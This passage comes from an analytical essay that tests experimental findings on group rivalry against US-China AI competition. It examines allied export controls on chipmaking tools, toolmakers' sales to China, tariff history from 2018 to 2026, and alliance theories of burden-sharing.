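| 2 | 193 fans of the football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 | Both preferences predicted contributions that harmed the rival fans |
| 3 | 425 American Democrats and Republicans | Altruistic people who cared more about outsiders gave more to the harmless pool in Halevy and colleagues' game |
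| 4 | 111 Nyangatom in Ethiopia | People near the border were more altruistic but no more parochial |
| 5 | 236 Americans | People were slightly more parochial towards groups with which they saw more conflict |

The Nyangatom study is the hardest test of whether rivals will treat each other decently. The Nyangatom fight neighbouring peoples, often with deaths, and most have been directly affected, for example because a relative was killed or injured. In the border area, 54% had been involved in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16% in the interior. The outsider in the experiment belonged to a hostile group, yet 100 of the 111 participants were only weakly parochial.

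People in the border area were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom than people in the interior were, by 0.40 standard deviations, which fits the usual effect of conflict on behaviour within a group. They were not measurably more parochial, perhaps because people in the interior saw the conflict as equally intense, even though they took less part in it. In the American study, perceived conflict made people more parochial, but only by 0.14 standard deviations. The same people also treated different outsiders differently, so parochialism isn't a trait that stays fixed across rivalries.

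People in these studies could not cooperate with the other group for mutual gain. The studies measured how much people value an outsider's welfare, but two groups can cooperate for selfish reasons even if neither cares about the other.

### What happens when rivals meet repeatedly

Repeated contact gives rival groups a reason to cooperate, because each can reward or punish what the other did last time. In four sessions of Goren and Bornstein's game, both teams stopped contributing. Players could talk only to their own teammates, so the teams had to make peace through their choices in the game.

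In the peaceful sessions, the teams kept the peace by copying each other. Players contributed only 4% of the time after a round in which nobody on the other team had contributed, but 86% of the time after a single contribution by the other team. In the other six sessions with discussion, players contributed more than 80% of the time even after the other team had held back completely, so holding back did not lead the other side to do the same.

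The clearest signals worked best. When a team went from three contributors to none in one round, the other team often did the same. When a team dropped from three to two, the other team could easily mistake it for an internal quarrel and a good moment to press the attack. In one session, a team cut its contributors from three to one and the other followed, but the truce later collapsed. A team that can't control its own members has trouble making a credible offer, and in the recordings, members of teams that made peace never voiced distrust of one another.

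These patterns within sessions might also arise because some teams were more peaceful to begin with. But in other experiments at the Hebrew University, the experimenters controlled how hard the rival group competed. Students contributed more against a competitive group and less against a peaceful one, so reciprocity was at least part of the cause.

### Why groups can be harder to deal with than individuals

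The strongest evidence against expecting rivals to cooperate comes from experiments comparing groups with individuals. In 2003, Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 such comparisons from games in which each side can gain by exploiting the other, and found that groups generally competed more than individuals did.

Goren and Bornstein discuss two explanations from the psychologists Insko and Schopler. One is fear. Members of a group expect the other group to compete and want to protect themselves. The other is greed. A person may be embarrassed to exploit someone who is cooperating, but group members can encourage one another to do it.

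This weakens the more hopeful results above, because the players in the experiments by Halevy and colleagues and by Aaldering and colleagues belonged to teams but made their choices as individuals. A team that had to agree on a joint policy might have treated the rivals worse. But Goren and Bornstein's teams discussed every round together, and some still made peace once they had enough time.

How much talking helps also depends on whether groups compete out of fear or greed. Bornstein and Gilula, in *The effect of between-group communication on conflict resolution*, had pairs of three-person groups play one of two games. In the fear game, a group had no reason to compete unless it expected the other group to compete. In the greed game, a group gained by competing if the other held back. The players talked within their groups and then met with the other group before each player decided individually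 what to do.

Every group in the fear game ended up contributing nothing, which was the best result for everyone. In the greed game, players still contributed 78% of the time. This difference makes sense because a rival's believable promise not to attack removes the reason to compete for a group that is only afraid, but gives a group that wants to win a good opportunity to attack.

Everyone in the experiment had a chance to meet the rivals, so it doesn't show how much of the peace in the fear game was due to the meeting. *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* compares different kinds of talk more directly. Two groups competed by making costly efforts, and each group's strength depended on the lowest effort among its members. Talk within groups made the competition more aggressive and lowered earnings, while talk between groups made it less destructive and raised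 them. In Halevy and colleagues' game, by contrast, talk within groups did no such harm, probably because players had another way to help their group.

### A strong and a weak prediction

The experiments support two different predictions about rivals. The stronger prediction is that rivalry stops people from dealing with outsiders. This is close to the economists Choi and Bowles's model, as Böhm and colleagues describe it, in which people who help insiders and avoid peaceful contact with outsiders become more common during conflict. The weaker prediction is that people put their own group first but will cooperate with outsiders when doing so does their group little harm.

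The evidence favours the weak version. In Aaldering and colleagues' experiment, players gave about a fifth of their money to a pool that helped both teams, even though their team would have earned more if they had given it to the team's own pool. Hostility did not prevent cooperation in Goren and Bornstein's game either. Teams that made peace voiced about as many competitive intentions towards their rivals as teams that fought to the end, but they stopped competing because they saw that they would earn more by stopping.

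I am only moderately confident in this. Few of the experiments let players help a rival, and groups compete more than individuals do, which is a reason to expect less cooperation between governments than between students choosing alone. The strong version may also be right in some cases, such as when one side can do harm without risk to itself.

Under the weak version, rivals may also stop talking if talks would give away an advantage, if each side fears that the other will exploit it, or if one side thinks it can win. Only the strong version predicts that rivalry will end talks that would help both sides and require little of either. A breakdown in any other talks between the United States and China would fit both versions.

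## Turning the experiments into predictions about governments

To apply these results to governments, a researcher has to decide what counts as a player, a contribution or a prize in the rivalry over AI. The table gives one way of doing this. It includes punishment because some versions of the public goods game let players pay to fine a free rider.

| Part of the game | Counterpart in the AI rivalry | Main difference |
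|---|---|---|
| Player | An allied government; in China, a firm or a provincial government | A government contains people who disagree with one another |
| Group | The American or the Chinese bloc | Members can renegotiate their place in it |
| Contribution | Export sales given up; in China, money spent on weaker domestic machines | One ally may have to make nearly the whole contribution |
| Prize | A lead in AI and the security that may come with it | Nobody announces a winner, and some members value winning more than others |
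| Punishment | American penalties on foreign firms and tariffs on allies; in China, pressure from Beijing | One powerful member does nearly all the punishing |
| Communication | Consultations among allies; summits and AI talks between the blocs | Much of it is secret |

The prize is the part of the experiments that least resembles the AI rivalry. Unlike the players in Puurtinen and Mappes's experiment, governments have only rough estimates of how close the race is, so they can't easily judge how much one more sacrifice would matter.

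### Where governments differ from players

In the games, the person who decides to contribute also pays. When the Dutch government blocks a sale, ASML's shareholders and employees bear most of the cost. A minister may therefore find it easy to block a sale, or may avoid doing so because the company lobbies hard and voters worry about jobs. This means Dutch policy can change after an election even if nothing has changed in China.

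The allies also differ greatly in size, whereas players in the experiments usually start with equal amounts. A small country receives a small share of the benefit from slowing China, but its firms may hold the technology that matters most.

Governments choose their partners, whereas participants in these experiments are assigned to groups. De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group formation and the evolution of human social organization*, argue that strangers form groups when helping one another benefits them over repeated interactions, and that identification with a group is more likely a result of cooperation than its cause. If the same is true of states, officials' speeches about shared values are poor evidence that loyalty produced an agreement on chips. The test also has to keep the bloc's membership fixed, because a researcher who drops each ally that refuses to cooperate will always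 find a cooperative bloc.

Finally, players in experiments usually decide about one thing, while leaders can trade one issue for another. In the agreement of 1 November 2025, China promised to suspend controls on rare earths, buy more American soybeans and curb payments linked to the ingredients of fentanyl, according to the WTO Center's *Summary of the US' tariff measures applied to China (since 2018)*. In return, the United States cut tariffs and proposed to suspend measures against Chinese shipping for a year. If Washington relaxes a chip control during such a bargain, it may do so to get something it wants more. That still counts as less sacrifice for the bloc, but it doesn't show that the members care less about one another.

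### Four predictions that could fail

The claim from the experiments becomes four predictions about what happens as rivalry rises.

| Prediction | Sign in its favour | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|
| More sacrifice: members bear more cost for their bloc | Governments block sales that their own firms would otherwise have made | Governments loosen their controls, or their firms take orders that another ally has given up |
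| Willing sacrifice: they do so without being forced | An ally acts before Washington asks, or restricts goods that American law can't reach | An ally acts only after a threat, or only in return for payment |
| Less dialogue: the blocs talk less about AI risks | Meetings become rarer, less senior or less productive | Meetings continue or increase |
| Less dialogue even when it is cheap: talks shrink where both sides would gain and neither would give much up | One side refuses to exchange warnings about AI accidents | Such exchanges survive while other talks collapse |

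Sacrifice is best measured in lost sales, meaning how much more the exporter would have sold without the rule. A ban on a machine that no Chinese factory wanted costs the exporter nothing, however strict it looks. Total exports can mislead because customers often rush to buy before a ban takes effect, so sales may rise in the year that a government tightens its rules.

Willingness is harder to judge because governments can be pressured to different degrees. An ally that acts first gives the best evidence of it. Acting on request is weaker evidence, since a request from a protector may carry an unspoken threat, and adopting matching controls in return for an American exemption is weaker still. A government that gives way only when Washington threatens its exporters is not acting willingly, even if its officials later say it was.

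To measure dialogue, a researcher should record who attended each meeting and whether anything came of it, as well as how many meetings took place, because two delegations can meet every month and agree on nothing. Talks require little sacrifice if they reveal little about either side's systems and don't require anyone to slow down. An agreement to report serious AI accidents nearly meets both conditions. Only the strong version of the claim about rivals predicts that even these talks will decline.

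All four predictions should also work in reverse. If sacrifice rises with rivalry, it should fall, or at least stop rising, when rivalry eases. Governments need time to write rules, so a year is a reasonable period to allow for a response. If rivalry rises sharply and a year later the allies have given up no further sales, the prediction about sacrifice has failed in that case. Too few such episodes have occurred since 2018 for a statistical test, so only repeated failures should lead us to reject the claim.

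### Measuring rivalry without using the outcomes

Measuring rivalry by new export controls and cancelled meetings would make the test circular, because these are also the outcomes that rivalry is supposed to explain. Tariffs, official language and the gap in AI capability are better measures, though each has faults.

Tariffs have exact dates and both sides set them. But President Trump raised tariffs on imports from every trading partner in 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions* (2026) records, so a high American tariff on China isn't by itself a sign of rivalry with China. Retaliation is a better sign, because *The Incidence of Tariffs* found that other countries mostly did not retaliate and that China was the important exception. The tariffs on allies may also have made them less willing to help Washington just as rivalry with China was peaking,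 so those tariffs might be the reason if allied cooperation did not rise in spring 2025.

Official language can show changes that tariffs miss. A fair comparison uses the same kind of document each time, such as the Chinese account of a leaders' meeting, because a summit statement is nearly always more polite than a speech to a domestic audience. It should also leave out the leaders' remarks about AI, because they are part of the dialogue that the test is meant to explain. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That remark should be left out, but Xi's call in the same meeting for a relationship of "strategic stability" is about relations in general and can count towards the measure of rivalry.

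Of the three measures, only the gap in AI capability is about AI itself. One way to measure it is to record when an American model and a Chinese model first reached the same score on a difficult test. If the American model did so in January and the Chinese model in September, the lag is eight months. Several tests are better than one, since a developer can tune a model to a particular test. A shorter lag means a closer contest, and in the worked example with tokens, a contribution was worth most when the contest was close. A researcher should use the lag at the start of each period, because the controls are meant to lengthen it, which makes it partly an outcome.

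No single test of AI capability covers 2018 to 2026, because researchers replace each test once it becomes too easy for the models. The capability gap is therefore more useful for comparing neighbouring periods than for tracking the whole span, and the periods below are based on tariffs and official conduct.

### Rivalry from 2018 to December 2026

The tariff figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026). They are approximate averages that exclude exemptions and many tariffs on particular industries.

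| Period | US tariff on Chinese goods | Chinese tariff on US goods | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | From 2.7% in 2017 to 19% | From 8% in 2017 to 21% | Rising |
| 2020–January 2025 | About 19% | About 21% | High; level in trade but not in technology |
| February–April 2025 | 39% in March, 164% in April | 21% in March, 146% in April | Highest |
| May–September 2025 | 49% | 31% | Lower, still high |
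| October 2025 | 49% | 31% | Rising again |
| November 2025–December 2026 | 39%, then 34%, then 36.5% in July 2026 | 31% | Lower in trade and diplomacy; unclear in AI |

Technology was part of the dispute from the beginning. In 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was forcing American companies to hand over technology and stealing it through cyberattacks. The United States then imposed tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese goods, and China imposed tariffs on $110 billion of American goods.

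In 2020 the two governments signed the Phase One trade deal, in which China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than at 2017 levels. Its purchases fell 60% short. The average American tariff was still 19% when Trump left office in early 2021 and about the same four years later, according to economist Chad Bown in EconoFact's *Assessing the Impact of the Liberation Day Tariffs* (2025). The steady average doesn't mean the rivalry stood still, because the Biden administration raised tariffs on some Chinese goods by 25% to 100% in 2024 and widened its technology controls that December.

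In early 2025, Trump added 20 percentage points to tariffs on Chinese goods over the fentanyl trade, which brought the average to 39%. In April he announced another 34 points because of the trade deficit. China matched them, and further rounds took the new tariffs to 125 points on each side. That raised the American average from 39% to its peak of 164%, and the Chinese average from 21% to 146%. China also restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In May both governments cut the 125 points to 10 for 90 days, and later extended the pause.

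A researcher who looked only at average tariffs would see the easing that followed the dispute of October 2025, but not the dispute itself. On 9 October, China announced new export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. The next day it announced port fees on American ships, to begin on the same day as American fees on Chinese ships. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at the end of the month. The United States suspended its higher tariffs until 10 November 2026 and halved the fentanyl tariff to 10%, according to JD Supra's *Trump Tariff Tracker*. China suspended the October mineral controls.

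Tariffs can also fall when relations haven't improved, and two changes in 2026 are weak evidence about AI. The average American tariff dropped to 34% in February because the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. It rose to 36.5% in July, when Washington penalised China for failing to ban imports made with forced labour.

The diplomatic record for 2026 is clearer. The September summit in Washington was the leaders' third meeting in less than a year (Rao, 2026, *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions*). It produced a two-month extension of the trade truce, tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an AI dialogue (Reuters, 2026, *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods*). China then suspended 24 percentage points of its April 2025 tariff on US goods for another two months from 10 November (Xinhua, 2026, *China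 extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods*). Without that extension, its average tariff on US goods would have risen from 31% back to about 55%.

Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump spoke of a "very special relationship". But they had not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted new American curbs on AI chips among the main tests of the détente.

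General tension therefore fell after October 2025, while competition over AI apparently did not. More talks in 2026 would fit the claim if "rivalry" means general tension, but would count against it if "rivalry" means the race in AI. The safest rule is to treat a prediction as well supported only if it holds under both meanings. Matching dates alone would not show causation, since other things changed in the same months.

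### What older theories of groups and alliances expect

Scholars had ideas about outside threats long before the experiments, and some of those ideas explain the same events without assuming any special loyalty to insiders. Those ideas are useful here where they predict different observations than the experiments do.

The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in the 1950s that conflict with outsiders unites a group, but only if its members already agree on basic matters and think the group is worth keeping. Otherwise the conflict can break it up. Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed evidence from four disciplines and concluded that the effect was "not uniformly true" and depended on other conditions. One of these may be whether the group can do anything about the threat. *Workers Under Stress* describes wartime studies in which people under stress drew together, but it also discusses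 a 1958 experiment by Hamblin in which groups became less united during a crisis they could not solve.

For export controls, Coser and Stein's argument implies that allies who think the controls work should move closer together as the threat grows, while allies who expect China to build its own machines anyway should not. The simple parochial account predicts that all of them will sacrifice more. If the response splits according to what each government already believed about China or the controls, Coser and Stein have the better explanation.

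In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treat defence as a public good for the alliance and assume that each member buys it out of national self-interest. Suppose a unit of defence costs 5. A large country values the first four units at 12, 8, 6 and 4, and a small ally values them at half as much, or 6, 4, 3 and 2. Alone, the large country would buy three units and the small one would buy one. In an alliance, the large country still buys three, and the small one free rides, buying none because a fourth unit is worth only 2 to it. Together they value that fourth unit at 6, more than it costs, but neither will pay for it, so the alliance has too little defence.

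Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on the 14 NATO members with armed forces in 1964. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence (rank correlation 0.49), with shares ranging from 1.7% in Luxembourg to 9% in the United States. Portugal was the main exception, at 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so a large part of its spending served its own aims. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73.

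The model predicts that a small ally will do less when Washington does more, whereas the parochial prediction is that the ally will do more as well. The clearest test is in goods that several allies make, such as deposition tools, where Japanese firms could take over the Chinese customers that American firms give up. War is a poor test, since Olson and Zeckhauser allow that burdens may even out in times of exceptional danger. They note that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew.

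Distrust among allies can also change the result. In Niou and Zeigler's model in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, allies who are also rivals free ride less, and weaker members commit a larger share of their resources than stronger ones. Large sacrifices by a weaker ally therefore do not prove goodwill.

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes how members of an alliance fear both abandonment, when an ally fails to help in a crisis, and entrapment, when an ally drags them into a conflict they don't want. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) write that support reassures an ally but may encourage it to act more aggressively. A government that depends on American protection might restrict chip exports because it fears losing that protection. Unlike loyalty, this fear should lead to larger sacrifices when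 American promises look doubtful, even if rivalry with China hasn't changed, and in countries that rely more on the United States for defence.

Snyder's argument about a world with two superpowers goes against the parochial claim more directly. He thought fears of abandonment were weak in the NATO of the 1980s, which left the allies free to quarrel. He also thought two superpowers could conciliate each other more easily than the many rival powers before 1914 could. For example, Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, understood that Germany felt encircled but feared losing France and Russia if he tried to reassure it. If the rivalry between the United States and China resembles the Cold War in this respect, the allies may argue over chips while Washington and Beijing keep talking, which would be the reverse of the parochial pattern. However, Snyder deliberately left domestic politics out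 of his model, so it omits the pressure that companies such as ASML and Nvidia put on governments, which is hard to ignore here.

The closest evidence from real conflicts is in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016), which reanalysed data from 16 studies of people exposed to war. In experimental games, exposure raised cooperation with people's own group by about 0.25 standard deviations. The effect on behaviour towards outsiders was 0.04 standard deviations, which is not statistically different from zero, though this estimate comes from only four studies. In Sierra Leone, for example, direct victims of the civil war were 23 percentage points less likely than non-victims to act selfishly towards people from their own village, but exposure had no comparable effect on how they treated people from a distant village.

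These results support the prediction about sacrifice but not the one about dialogue. War made people more generous to insiders but did not make them treat outsiders measurably worse. But in Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought each other, exposure to violence reduced trust within villages. An alliance whose members are in a trade war with one another may be more like those villages than like a community attacked from outside.

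The evidence transfers poorly to governments. Bauer and colleagues compared more and less affected people in the same societies, so they could not estimate what war did to a whole country. A tariff is also very different from an armed attack. They found similar effects among victims of crime, which suggests that war between groups may not be the essential cause.

In their data, the increase in cooperation did not fade in the years after the fighting, a pattern still worth looking for among governments. If rivalry changes governments in the same lasting way, allies should have kept making new sacrifices after the truce of October 2025. If governments respond to current rivalry, as the players in the games did, new sacrifices should have become rarer. Because controls stay in force until someone repeals them, the survival of old ones can't show which explanation is right.

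## Allied controls on chips and chipmaking tools, 2018 to January 2025

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, according to ITPro's *Report claims US pressured Dutch government to scrap China trade deal*. The machine never shipped. Over the next five years the Netherlands and Japan restricted many more kinds of equipment, yet their toolmakers sold far more to China at the end of that period than at the start.

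### The Dutch decision on EUV

Washington could not legally block the EUV sale. American rules covered many high-tech goods made abroad only if US-made components exceeded 25% of their value, and a Commerce Department audit found that ASML's machine was below that threshold. The Trump administration therefore lobbied the Dutch to cancel the sale. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch government and that White House officials showed the prime minister a classified intelligence report. The export licence expired on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government chose not to renew it, according to Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*.

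ASML bore the cost. The Dutch could have refused Washington without exposing ASML to American penalties, though Reuters reports that the Commerce Department later considered lowering the 25% threshold. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) describes a Dutch defence ministry memo from October 2020. In it, the ministry concluded that exporting advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons. The ministry also noted that the United States, "our most important strategic security partner", had made an emphatic appeal. The memo suggests mixed motives, since agreement about the threat and dependence on American protection both fit the decision.

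In 2020 Washington turned to its own law. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei to comply with American controls and lost a large customer, but this is weak evidence of Taiwan's willingness to cooperate. Washington, too, was reluctant to give up sales. When the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List that December, it said it would generally refuse licences only for equipment specifically required to make chips of 10 nanometres or below. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The department approved 110 and refused 22.

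### The American controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration banned the sale of high-end AI chips to anyone in China. It also required a licence to ship 11 types of chipmaking tool that are useful only for advanced chips. Tools that can make both older and advanced chips needed a licence only if they were going to a factory that made advanced ones, such as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories were likely to be refused. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help factories that made advanced chips, even if the machines were foreign.

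At first, only American toolmakers took losses, because Washington imposed controls without waiting for its allies. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could and because the administration wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear a cost it refused to bear itself. In a public goods game, this corresponds to the largest player contributing first and hoping the others will follow.

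Japan and the Netherlands had a strong incentive not to join the American controls. Their companies had avoided competing with American firms in these tools because development costs billions, but with American sellers shut out of China, sales there might have repaid the investment. CSIS estimates that China would have needed decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. If China had received that help, the United States would have lost sales and created new competitors without slowing China much.

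### The agreement of January 2023 and the rules that followed

Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement with the United States at talks in Washington in late January 2023, although some officials preferred to call it an "understanding". The White House spokesman John Kirby declined to say whether the countries had agreed to anything (The Diplomat, 2023). People with knowledge of the agreement told CSIS that it restricted advanced lithography and barred Dutch and Japanese firms from selling China the tools that American firms no longer could, a practice known as backfilling.

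The governments kept the terms secret, probably to avoid Chinese retaliation, so outsiders cannot list everything Washington offered or threatened. Washington had already accepted losses for its own firms, and in December 2022 it put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. This made it harder for a potential competitor of ASML and Nikon to buy foreign parts, and CSIS thinks it helped win Dutch and Japanese support. The Dutch and Japanese shared the American fear of free riding. They worried that foreign competitors would replace them if they left the Chinese market, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*.

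Each country wrote its own rules. Japan announced in March 2023 that 23 types of chipmaking tool would need an export licence, and the requirement took effect in July. The Dutch government also announced its plans in March, but its rules did not take effect until September. By the end of the year, it had restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced immersion DUV models. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2100i and NXT:2050i, fell to zero in 2024.

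The delay between announcing the controls and enforcing them weakened the policy. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that Allen and Goldston cite.

### From requests to conditional exemptions

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so a seller can weaken a factory by refusing to service them. In April 2024 the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese firms already owned (Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024). The Dutch never adopted a general ban like the American one, though they reportedly declined to renew one ASML licence for servicing and spare parts.

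In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own export licences for ASML's less advanced immersion lithography machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States already required licences to ship these machines to certain advanced Chinese factories. The new rule therefore gave the Dutch government more say over these sales, but it did not ban sales to China. ASML bore any further loss, which was probably small.

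The American rules of 2 December 2024 went much further, adding 140 entities to the Entity List and restricting high-bandwidth memory. They also extended the foreign direct product rule to tools containing any chip made with American technology, which covers practically every complex machine. This extension did not apply to 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls of their own. South Korea did not qualify, so the rule covered Korean tools and memory, though the country might later be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls.

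This combined an offer with a threat. It also hurt Americans, because China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Holland & Knight, 2024).

Both exempt allies announced new restrictions within seven weeks. On 15 January 2025 the Netherlands added measuring and testing equipment, effective from April, and two days later Japan proposed adding 21 items. After October 2022 they had taken about five months to announce any. They may have moved faster this time because they had become better at coordinating, but by then they also had an exemption to protect.

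The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which Washington never enforced, governed what countries could buy. Its top group of 18 partners included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. The rule was also the first to control exports of certain model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training.

Under this rule, Washington offered its partners chips, and the burden fell on American chip sellers and the countries in the middle group. South Korea joined the top group a month after Washington had judged its controls on chipmaking tools inadequate, so membership was not simply a reward for matching controls. The top group excluded several EU members, and two members of the European Commission objected that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk". The rule shows which countries Washington regarded as partners, but no ally gave up export sales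 because of it.

### How closely the controls matched

By January 2025 the three governments controlled similar advanced tools, but they treated buyers and repairs quite differently.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced tools | 11 types from October 2022; later more than three dozen | The best immersion DUV models from 2023; more in 2024 and 2025 | 23 types from July 2023; 21 more items proposed in January 2025 |
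| Tools for both old and new chips | Licence needed for factories making advanced chips | No equivalent general rule | No equivalent general rule |
| Named buyers | Entity List, including major Chinese chipmakers | No public list | List limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Servicing | Licence needed to support advanced Chinese factories | No general ban | No general ban |
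| Licence decisions | Usually refusal for Chinese-owned advanced factories | Case by case | Reportedly no presumption of refusal |
| Official target | China | No country named | No country named |

The allies may have restricted more than their public lists show. Allen and Goldston found no allied controls on named Chinese AI and chip companies, "at least not publicly", but the House Select Committee on the CCP reports that both countries restricted some tools for particular users. Dutch officials can also refuse a licence without publishing a new rule.

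Part of the gap comes from the law. The allies built their export controls around international agreements against the spread of weapons. Adding an item to the most important one, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires the consent of every member, including Russia. But in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan acted outside Wassenaar. The Dutch used an article of EU law that lets member states act alone for public security, and the Japanese used a 1949 trade law. Allen and Goldston therefore argue that legal limits cannot fully explain the delay, and that weak American diplomacy or a lack of political will among the allies must explain the rest.

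### Toolmakers' sales to China

The five largest toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron) earned $38 billion in China in 2024, according to the House committee. This was 39% of their revenue and 66% more than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion that year. ASML's sales changed especially fast. The table shows the share of its machines that went to China.

| ASML machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
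|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV, an older type | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

These are shares of units. China's share of ASML's 2024 revenue was only 36%, because the EUV machines it sold elsewhere cost far more.

Sales could have risen for at least three reasons. Chinese factories may have stockpiled tools because they expected new restrictions. The toolmakers may have been filling old orders. Or allied firms may have been free riding by selling to customers that American firms could no longer supply. Stockpiling should raise sales for all suppliers, including American ones, whereas free riding should raise allied firms' sales mainly to the customers American firms had to give up.

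Much of the evidence suggests that Chinese customers were stockpiling tools. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that the three American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, and that ASML and the leading Japanese firms also did better there. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another toolmaker, said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and a Lam executive described customers building up inventory. Some toolmakers told the House committee that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers fill Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022. All of these companies had an interest in an innocent explanation, but allied free riding does not easily explain the American firms' growth.

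There is also evidence of free riding. In 2024 the three American firms sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list at the time of sale. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The two firms' combined sales to these companies had more than tripled since 2022. The committee says the American firms' sales to such companies fell by 56%, although a footnote in its report gives a 16% increase. By either figure, the allied firms' sales grew much faster.

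But the tripling exaggerates the change in behaviour, because the lists also grew. Suppose ASML sells $1 billion of machines a year to each of two factories, and Washington lists one in 2022 and the other in 2023. ASML's sales to listed factories double, though it sells no more than before. Something similar happened in December 2022, when Washington listed YMTC, a memory-chip maker that bought from all five toolmakers.

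The two allied firms' sales to listed companies grew by roughly $2.8 billion, while the five toolmakers' total sales in China grew by about $15 billion. Even if all the growth in sales to listed companies were free riding, it would account for only about a fifth of the five toolmakers' growth in China. This rough estimate leaves out sales to advanced factories that Washington had not yet listed, such as those of the memory maker CXMT.

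ASML and Tokyo Electron also free rode in different ways. ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so it wasn't taking sales from American firms. It kept supplying factories that American firms could no longer fully equip, which made the American sacrifice less effective. Tokyo Electron does compete with American firms in deposition and etching, where it could replace them. But it also sells coating machines, which American firms hardly make. The committee's figures do not separate these products, so they don't show whether Japanese firms filled the gap, as Olson and Zeckhauser's alliance model would lead us to expect.

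American companies looked for gaps in the rules as well. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to listed Chinese companies fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that Washington had not yet listed rose by $2 billion. American toolmakers also shipped more from factories abroad. In 2021, their sales to China were 1.6 times the value of chipmaking equipment exported from the United States to China. In 2024, they were 3.1 times that value. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that covered only exports from the United States.

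### South Korea, Taiwan and Germany

South Korea gave up less than any other core ally. Customers in China, including foreign companies that assemble products there, bought about 60% of its chip exports in 2022, worth $66 billion. Samsung and SK Hynix had also committed more than $20 billion to factories in China. Seoul feared Chinese retaliation and did not adopt controls like those of the Netherlands and Japan. In August 2024 it changed its trade law to let it adopt controls agreed by a smaller group of countries, but it had not used this power for advanced chip technology by March 2025.

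Soon after October 2022, Washington helped protect these interests by giving South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep buying American tools for their factories in China. This may have kept Seoul friendly, but it also made it easier for Seoul to do nothing. South Korea did free ride in this period, though it had more to lose than most allies.

Taiwan is nearly the reverse case. It announced early that it would support enforcement of the October 2022 rule, and it required licences to send 12 categories of chipmaking equipment to China. But it had limited its chipmakers' investment on the mainland since 2002, long before the AI rivalry. Like Portugal's military spending in the 1960s, Taiwan's restrictions served its own aims, including protecting its chip industry, which it hopes will deter an attack.

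The rules were not fully enforced. In October 2024, analysts found TSMC-made components in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, and reporters found that TSMC had made chips for a Chinese firm, Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. The United States responded in January 2025 with stricter checks on chip manufacturers. This failure to police customers is weak evidence that Taiwan's government was unwilling to help.

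Germany is outside the core bloc, but the German company Carl Zeiss supplies optics that ASML needs. In March 2024 *Bloomberg* reported that American officials had asked the German government to block shipments of Zeiss components to China and that it was reluctant. Four months later Germany put wafer inspection and dry etching equipment on its national control list. German officials told Allen and Goldston that they did this to align with the United States. Germany acted after American pressure, but before the December rule made alignment a condition for exemption.

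### Two errors in reading the record

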